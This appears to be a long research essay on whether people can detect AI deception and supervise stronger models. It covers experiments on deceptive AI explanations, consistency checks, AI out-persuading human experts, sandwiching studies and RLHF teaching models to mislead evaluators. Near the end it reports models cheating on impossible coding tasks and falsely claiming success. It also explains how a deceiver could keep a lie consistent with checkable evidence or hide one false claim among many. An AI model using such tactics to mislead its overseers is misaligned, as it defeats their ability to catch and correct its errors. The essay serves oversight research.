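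Invalid logic made deceptive explanations less convincing when they defended false headlines, but made almost no difference when they argued that true headlines were false. Danry and colleagues put the effect for false headlines at 0.35 points, measured relative to the effect of invalid logic on honest explanations. The simple difference between valid and invalid deceptive explanations was smaller (about 2.58 compared with 2.35). Perhaps people need a decent argument to believe something odd but will doubt a true report on much weaker grounds.

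Reasoning ability did not clearly protect participants from deceptive feedback. They took a short version of the cognitive reflection test, whose questions tempt people to give a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. People who do well on this test are usually better at telling true news from false, but in this study participants' scores made no significant difference to how the feedback affected them.

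Self-reported knowledge didn't help either. Danry and colleagues report that people who considered themselves more knowledgeable believed false headlines more when the AI gave a deceptive explanation, and suggest that overconfidence may be the cause. Their regression also supports a milder reading, in which deceptive explanations left these people about as easy to mislead as everyone else. They believed false headlines less than others did with the other kinds of feedback, and deceptive explanations mostly removed that advantage.

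A parallel experiment, in which 610 people rated trivia statements, replicated only some of these results. Wrong verdicts again misled people, and deceptive explanations again changed ratings more than honest ones did. But giving reasons for a wrong verdict did not make it detectably more misleading, and neither logical validity nor self-reported knowledge significantly changed the effect of deceptive explanations. The evidence that people notice bad logic is therefore a modest effect, found for one kind of statement, with explanations from a model that is now very old.

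### Contradictions are easier to see than gaps

A contradiction should be easier to notice than a conclusion that doesn't quite follow. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable. The researchers started with sound explanations and damaged some by adding a contradiction, inventing a detail or removing a necessary step. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error.

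Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with contradictions, 66% of those with invented details and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound explanations. They were therefore about 4.5 times as likely to report an error in a contradictory explanation as in a sound one, and 2.5 times as likely to report one in an explanation with a missing step. When people try to spot liars by watching them, they judge a liar to be dishonest about 1.2 times as often as they do a truthful person.

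These readers knew from the question that there might be an error, and they could compare invented details with the picture. Even so, they noticed fewer errors when the explanation used confident phrases such as "without doubt". People who agreed with the AI's verdict also tended to notice fewer errors, as one would expect if they saw less reason to look.

People can also miss explicit contradictions in an explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with access to a language model's answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage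 of water than lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

People accepted the wrong answer 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when it contradicted itself. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so anyone who noticed one had strong evidence of an error. The comparison is rough because the contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. The explanations were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge, so people would probably miss more contradictions in a long technical report.

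Readers at least seem willing to apply logic to AI text. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), people rated comments with fallacies 1.47 points below sound comments when neither had a label. The gap was 1.28 points when the comments were labelled as written by an AI. Labelling them as written by a human made readers more forgiving and reduced the gap to 0.42 points.

### How a false account becomes consistent

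The chatbot could make its argument about vaccines valid by adding the premise that the two processes emit more than all the world's power stations, farms and vehicles put together. A reader who checks only the logic would then find nothing wrong. Most people know enough about power stations to doubt the new premise, but they couldn't spot a similar problem on a subject they knew nothing about.

Some invented figures illustrate how this affects the coherence check. Suppose that honest accounts contain a visible contradiction 5% of the time, through ordinary slips, and a careless deceiver's accounts contain one 40% of the time. A contradiction is then eight times as likely in a deceptive account as in an honest one. Honest accounts are about 1.6 times as likely to lack one (0.95/0.60), so finding none would raise a 50% probability of honesty to about 61%. If a capable deceiver leaves visible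 contradictions in only 6% of its accounts, that ratio falls to 0.95/0.94, and the reader learns almost nothing from finding an account consistent.

Training could make models' wrong answers harder to spot without anyone intending it. If human raters mark down contradictions, RLHF will make contradictions rarer. Some of that drop may come from the model being right more often, and some from its wrong answers becoming more consistent. Raters can't tell the difference unless they can check the answers in some other way.

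An explanation can also be coherent without describing how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read a model's written reasoning and tried to identify which steps depended on which. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when a substantial majority agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time.

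### Whether lies are harder to keep consistent than truths

Sperber (2001), in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, points out that lies become hard to maintain, as anyone who has tried knows. The liar has to embellish the lie to fit what the audience knows, and each embellishment may contradict an earlier one. A truthful speaker doesn't have this problem, because true statements never contradict one another. If this asymmetry holds for AI systems, a patient questioner should be able to expose a deceptive one.

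Keeping a lie consistent takes more work than telling the truth, but how much more depends on the liar. Ten claims make 45 pairs that might conflict, and 100 claims make 4,950, so a person working from memory in the middle of a conversation soon loses track. A language model can have the whole transcript available and check a draft answer against every earlier one before giving it. It may have plenty of capacity to spare for this extra work.

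A deceptive argument only has to be consistent enough to pass the checks its audience is likely to make. Sperber describes an arms race in which listeners begin to check for coherence, and speakers respond by displaying it, with words like "therefore" and "since". He thinks honest argument is still harder to fake than honest testimony, but he is describing people who take turns speaking and listening, so both sides reason about equally well. If the speaker reasons much better than the audience, the only limit on the deception is how much the audience can check.

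Weaker judges can prove that a stronger system has made a mistake. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) do this by asking the system related questions whose answers must be consistent. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

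The researchers tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Any amateur can see that rotating or mirroring a board changes nothing about the game if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Yet when 200,000 such positions were rotated and mirrored, the engine's ratings of the same position differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The engine became more consistent as it searched more, but slowly, with eight times as much search cutting failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check. A program that looked specifically for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

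This is encouraging, but the chess engine was not trying to deceive anyone. It rated each position separately, without trying to match its other answers. Fluri and colleagues suggest that similar tests might catch lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. But a deceptive system that recognised the test could give matching answers.

Questioners can make this harder by putting related questions to separate copies of the system that cannot see one another's answers, as police question suspects in different rooms. Suspects who haven't agreed on a story usually differ on the details, but copies of one model may not, because they can work out the same false story independently. The method works best when the copies would have to invent many arbitrary details, such as times and names, to support the lie.

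Ordinary users don't question a chatbot so systematically. In a small preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again, using follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose more often than it fell. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, spent three more rounds checking individual facts, and reached the right answer.

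Cross-examination is most likely to work against a stronger reasoner when the answers have consequences that the questioner can check and the AI can't control. Suppose an AI falsely reports that it ran 1,000 tests on a program. A manager asks how long each test took, and it says three minutes. That comes to 50 hours, but the bill shows only nine hours of computer time, so the manager can catch the lie without being able to read code. If the AI had seen the bill, it could have said 30 seconds, which comes to a little over eight hours and would have been consistent with the bill.

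The manager would find it harder to catch a system that ran all 1,000 tests and left three failures out of its report. Every statement in the report could be true, so there would be no contradiction to find. Questioning can still help. If the manager asks whether any tests failed, the system has to admit the failures, refuse to answer, or tell a lie that the test logs might expose. But the manager or a second AI has to think of the question.

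## AI systems against champion debaters and canvassers

An AI can write far faster than anyone can question it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) argue that this speed largely explains why AI systems now change people's minds more than skilled human persuaders do.

Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated how far they agreed with one of ten policy proposals for the UK, on a scale from 0 to 100. Either a stranger or a language model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, then argued for the proposal in a conversation with them, and they rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

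The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Pay per hour | Preparation | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 | About 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
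| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The best persuader in each of the stronger groups won £1,000. The debaters and tournament performers also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. The tournament had started with 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten proposals, picking those they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

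Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who matched the AI. Of the 275 people who took part in the first two experiments, the best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average.

Coaching didn't help the debaters much. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and contained more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The AI's lead over them, counting only AI conversations from the same experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

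In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from the same firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. Canvassers might also do better face to face.

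### Why the AI systems won

Earlier experiments had suggested that people respond to information more than to rhetoric. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in the UK. They gave each model one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across the eight instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

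If claims are what persuade people, an AI has an advantage because it can write more in less time. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

To test this explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI systems to the debaters' pace, with about 55 words per message and a wait of about 92 seconds. These slower systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation. They were as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

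This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experiment changed the AI's pace directly. But it changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Participants' ratings suggest that information was important. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but lowered their ratings of how well understood they felt by only 7. The number of claims also predicted which human groups were more persuasive.

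The experiment's rules may have exaggerated the AI's lead. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner who could paste in prepared paragraphs would make more claims per minute, though finding the right paragraph would still take time.

It is also unclear why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little persuasive force, or a long list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also wrongly take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

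### Persuasive models made more false claims

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and rated 81% of them accurate. Changes that made the models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

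The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Persuasiveness was also unrelated to the number of inaccurate claims once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. Perhaps a model that has to make a lot of factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

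Truth and persuasion need not conflict. Training models to imitate successful conversations made their claims about five percentage points more accurate without making the models less persuasive. On most policy questions there are facts to support either side, so an advocate has little need to lie. GPT-4o lost much more persuasiveness when Costello and colleagues required it to argue truthfully for conspiracy theories, which have fewer facts in their favour.

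### How much a listener can check

Participants in the 2026 experiments barely noticed which persuaders were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

They had little time to check the claims. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes leaves about 23 seconds for each, including reading messages and writing replies, while looking up a single statistic can take several minutes. Comparing a claim with what one already knows is much quicker, which may be why the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

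Suppose a listener has time to look up three of the 37 claims and picks them at random. If 11 are false, she has about a two in three chance of finding at least one, which should make her doubt the others. But if only one claim is false and the argument depends on it, her chance of picking it is 3 in 37, or 8%. It would be 25% if the AI had made 12 claims. Making many claims therefore protects a careful liar more than a careless one. The listener can improve her chances by asking which claims the conclusion depends on and looking those up first.

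A follow-up survey counts against the idea that the AI won because people were too rushed to think. Psychologists expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster, so if that idea were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect, but the comparison is rough because so little of either effect remained.

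### Being persuaded is not being deceived

None of these experiments shows that people ended up with worse opinions. The policy questions had no agreed right answers, and giving money to Save the Children isn't a mistake. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone who changes her mind about a housing policy after learning six relevant facts has responded sensibly. She may even be better informed than if she had talked to a human campaigner, because some of the models were accurate in a larger share of their claims than the human persuaders were.

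She might have changed her mind just as much if the facts had been false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in the 2026 experiments. If listeners can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, they depend on whoever builds and instructs the model to keep it accurate.

### Little sign of mass persuasion outside experiments

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found almost no evidence that AI was changing many minds in elections, even though one might expect this if AI is more persuasive than champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, yet they lost badly and did worse than the polls had predicted in key races. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT had also attracted little attention from real people.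 The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 experiments, has also reported little evidence that people are using conversational AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

The advertisements are weak evidence about chatbots. A video can't answer a viewer's objections, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Republican strategists also suggested to Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that campaigns may improve. Tadepalli's figures on text messages are better evidence. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, 1.7% replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about three in every thousand voters the campaign tried to reach.

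Simon also thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to take part. Simon cites the group's estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but not enough to transform elections.

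*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The quiet chatbot may have had few chances to argue, since it had to wait for participants to raise the subject.

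AI can persuade people outside the lab when they want to hear an argument. Linch describes a covert study in which researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The AI's accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. Some used false identities, and one posed as a rape victim.

### A judge who is paid to listen

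Someone who supervises an AI system is more like a user of that forum than like a voter who ignores a text message. Her job is to read the AI's case, so the bottleneck that Tadepalli and Simon describe doesn't protect her. Participants in the 2026 experiments were in a similar position, as they earned about £12 an hour for discussing a subject they hadn't chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it.

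The fact that persuasive effects fade gives the judge little protection. She usually gives her verdict soon after reading the argument, when its effect is strongest, and a model trained on that verdict learns from it even if she later changes her mind. She may also have weaker prior opinions than voters do. Many voters have already made up their minds about immigration, but few people have a settled view on whether a particular piece of software is safe.

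Knowing that she is dealing with an AI could make a judge more careful or less careful. Tomaino found that people argued less when they believed their partner was a machine. Participants in the 2026 experiments didn't know what they were talking to, so a judge who does know might resist less than they did.

A judge has some advantages over the participants, however. Nobody paid them to reach the right answer, whereas a judge can earn more for being right and may have hours to look things up. She can also set the terms of the conversation. She might require the AI to identify the claims its conclusion depends on, or limit the length of its messages, as debate rules can.

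Limiting the AI to a human pace cut its 14-point persuasive effect by about four points. That alone doesn't show that a limit would make judges more accurate, because shorter messages leave out true claims as well as false ones. Researchers need to test this on questions with known answers.

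## Non-experts checking the answers of a stronger model

Researchers can test whether people can check a stronger model by using questions that experts have already answered. Non-experts try to answer them with the model's help, and researchers score their answers against the experts'. Researchers call this design *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

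*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind, run at the AI company Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other answered questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, which is too little time to read the story.

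| Task | People alone | Model alone (best result) | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Story questions | 49% | 67% | 77% |

People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone on both tasks. Some said they had asked it for specific facts before asking for an answer, or restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

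Bowman and colleagues did not think this method was good enough for high-stakes decisions. When participants' combined confidence in an exam answer reached the maximum of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Someone judging a superhuman AI would not have that help.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

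In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They were most accurate when they didn't consult it at all, and less accurate when they had restarted the conversation. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

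Questioning the model may not have done harm, since people presumably asked it more about the questions they found harder. But the pattern is what we would expect if participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy alone could produce the improvement. Suppose a person knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others. Without the model, she scores 43% + (57% / 4), or 57%, the same as Bowman's participants. If she instead accepts the model's answer without checking it whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right on 66% of those questions, she scores 43% + (0.66 × 57%), or 81%. That is more than the participants achieved with the model.

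Her advantage over the model alone is

share of questions she knows × the model's error rate on those questions,

which here is 0.43 × 0.34, or about 15 points. It falls to zero once the model knows everything she knows, even if the model still makes many mistakes on other questions. All the remaining mistakes are then in answers she cannot judge from her own knowledge.

The story questions are harder to explain this way. Nobody knew the answers in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on these questions. Participants reported asking the model for quotations and then searching the story for them, so they seem to have done some real checking, but they had a text to check the model against.

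### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment, described fully in a longer 2025 version of the paper, with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. When the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They spent about seven minutes questioning it on each one, without using the internet, and had a list of tips drawn from the earlier experiment.

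Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its original answer to every question.

When the model's original answer was wrong, participants still reached the right answer in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of these, the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from different replies, or did both. The coherence check succeeded here, although Recchia and colleagues doubt that it would work against a competent deceiver.

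Across all questions, participants agreed with the model about 82% of the time when it was right and up to 63% of the time when it was wrong, so their agreement had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

Half the participants could also read two short arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before they questioned it. These participants deferred to the model less and were more often right when it was wrong. Overall they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Their stated probabilities were also somewhat less accurate, probably because this model is right three times in four, so people who confidently defer to it are usually right.

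Accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight for the same reason. A judge who accepts everything this model produces is 75% accurate and has a false positive rate of 100%. If the model were right 99% of the time, she would be 99% accurate but still never catch an error. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any oversight method with simple deference to the model.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

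Seven minutes without outside sources is a hard test, so the second experiment gave people more time and let them use the web. The researchers paid 106 British freelancers $17.50 per question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered much the same subjects, with surgery in place of medicine. For each question, participants estimated which answer was right, read an answer from GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, half of them with suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

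Participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer. The suggestions may have been too poor to help. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Searching the web made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so searching had some value. But many participants seem to have treated the absence of contrary evidence as strong support. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

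A small rise in confidence can be reasonable when a search finds nothing wrong. Suppose a 20-minute search exposes one in five wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A person who gives the model's answer a 75% chance of being right and finds nothing against it should raise that to 79%. But one in five people checking a wrong answer will find the error and drop to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 63%, but the participants' average rose.

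Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in average confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, and suggest that people became more confident in an answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Some participants may also have given up on judging the answers themselves. One found a legal question too difficult and leaned towards GPT-4's answer because GPT-4 was usually right. Deferring in this way could also raise confidence in wrong answers, without any bias in how people read the evidence.

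A comparison group of ten people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 main participants, but two others scored only 50% and 58%, and ten people are too few for firm conclusions. Still, if research alone is about as accurate as the model, a person who combines the two well might be more accurate than either alone. Seeing the model's answer first may have stopped the research from being an independent check. Bowman and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem.

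This suggests that judges should investigate a question before reading the model's answer. But sometimes they can guess the answer. For example, someone judging whether a powerful model is safe already knows the model will say it is, and may be inclined to believe it because it is right about so much else.

### What changes when a model learns from its judge

The models in these experiments did not learn from their judges. Under RLHF they would, and a judge who seems accurate enough at the start can then become much less accurate.

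Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and the judge approves 80% of them. Another 45% are plainly wrong, and she approves 12% of those. The remaining 5% are wrong in ways she cannot see, and she approves 92% of those. (A hidden error can win more approval than the truth because the truth is sometimes surprising or hard to follow, while a false answer can be whatever she expects.) Her accuracy is

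(0.50 × 0.80) + (0.45 × 0.88) + (0.05 × 0.08) = 80%.

The non-expert's mistakes about hidden errors hardly affect this figure, because such errors are rare. But a model trained for approval does best when the only errors it makes are hidden ones.

Suppose the company keeps only the approved answers after each round of training, and the next version of the model produces the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as in the approved set.

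| Rounds of training | Right | Plainly wrong | Wrong in hidden ways | Approved | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 87% | 2% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| 10 | 71% | 0% | 29% | 83% | 59% |
| 20 | 38% | 0% | 62% | 87% | 35% |
| 30 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 90% | 17% |

At first the training works and removes nearly all the obvious errors. After that, the model can gain more approval only by replacing right answers with hidden errors, and it slowly does so. The approval rate rises throughout, so a company that watched only this figure would think the model was steadily improving.

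Real training is more complicated. Developers usually limit how far a model can move from its starting point, and they may stop training early. Right answers may also be easier for a model to learn than convincing wrong ones. The example shows what training rewards, but only experiments can measure how strongly that incentive affects a real model.

### The 2024 experiment on misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two models that are small and old by current standards. On the reading task, one model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. On the programming task, the other model wrote a program to solve a problem.

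Asking people to rate every answer during training would cost too much, so developers usually train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and another that had learned from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

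Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people on the reading task had three minutes per question. The ten students on the programming task had ten minutes and could run each program on test cases they wrote. Both groups generally earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
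|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by up to 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and by 18.3 on the programming task, while the answers became barely more accurate. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They still used their full three minutes on reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

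The trained models' wrong answers were better at passing the checks people used. On the reading task, the original model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on those tests.

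### Criticism of the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that serious faults in the training code may explain much of this. The code cut the stories in the reading task to about a tenth of their average length. According to a check they ran with GPT-4o, the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer more than 85% of the questions. The reward model's input didn't include the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

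Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

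The original team replies in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They explain that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because a human rater with little time could not check a long text either. They also point out that many developers cut long texts during training. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its training as standard.

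People still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever produced those answers. But on most reading questions the model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so the model could mainly learn to persuade. A superhuman model would be able to find the right answer even when its judge could not recognise it. An experiment closer to that case would give the story to the model and withhold it from the rater, but neither team tried this.

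The critics accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and later work found signs of it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers after RLHF, a 48% increase. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, paltering (misleading with true statements), vague wording and unverified claims. These measures cover misleading language, but not how many people it misled.

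### The errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

Some developers hope to use AI systems to do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if none of the systems is trying to sabotage the work.

Much of this research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a stronger one. If developers train AI systems to do such work by rewarding human approval, the training removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

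This can happen even when training improves the work overall. In the invented example, two rounds of training reduced errors from 50% of answers to 13%. But the share of errors that were hidden rose from 10% to 87%, and the share the judge caught fell from 80% to 19%. If she assumed she was still catching 80%, she would greatly underestimate how many errors were getting past her.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why reviewers might miss an AI's errors. Its mistakes may not resemble human ones. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being examined that it is in a test. AI systems can also produce more research than people have time to review carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

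Sound papers can also together lead to a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new system is safe. If they are independent, they raise even odds to 1,024 to 1. But if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the odds near 2 to 1. Research by copies of one model is especially likely to share assumptions because the copies have the same training.

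Human researchers also want to please reviewers, and their work contains errors that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but think that training optimises AI work for approval more strongly. Their argument is mostly theoretical, though they cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. These results show that models will pass off failure as success, but not that they make errors no reviewer can find, since testers caught the behaviour. Direct evidence of such errors is hard to get because researchers can only count errors that someone has found.

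### When later outcomes would correct the problem

Mistakes that get past reviewers are often found later. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory counted against it. Could this kind of feedback correct a model that had learned to produce hidden errors?

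Suppose the company in the invented example withdraws its approval whenever an answer turns out to be wrong. If a fraction *d* of the approved hidden errors comes to light, hidden errors keep their approval 0.92 × (1 − *d*) of the time. Right answers keep theirs 80% of the time, so they become the better choice once *d* exceeds 13%, and exposing one in seven of the approved hidden errors would be enough.

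This calculation assumes that every hidden error is equally likely to be discovered. If some kinds are never discovered, training will favour them, just as it favoured hidden errors over obvious ones. Later outcomes can therefore solve the problem only if every kind of error the model can learn to make has a reasonable chance of being discovered.

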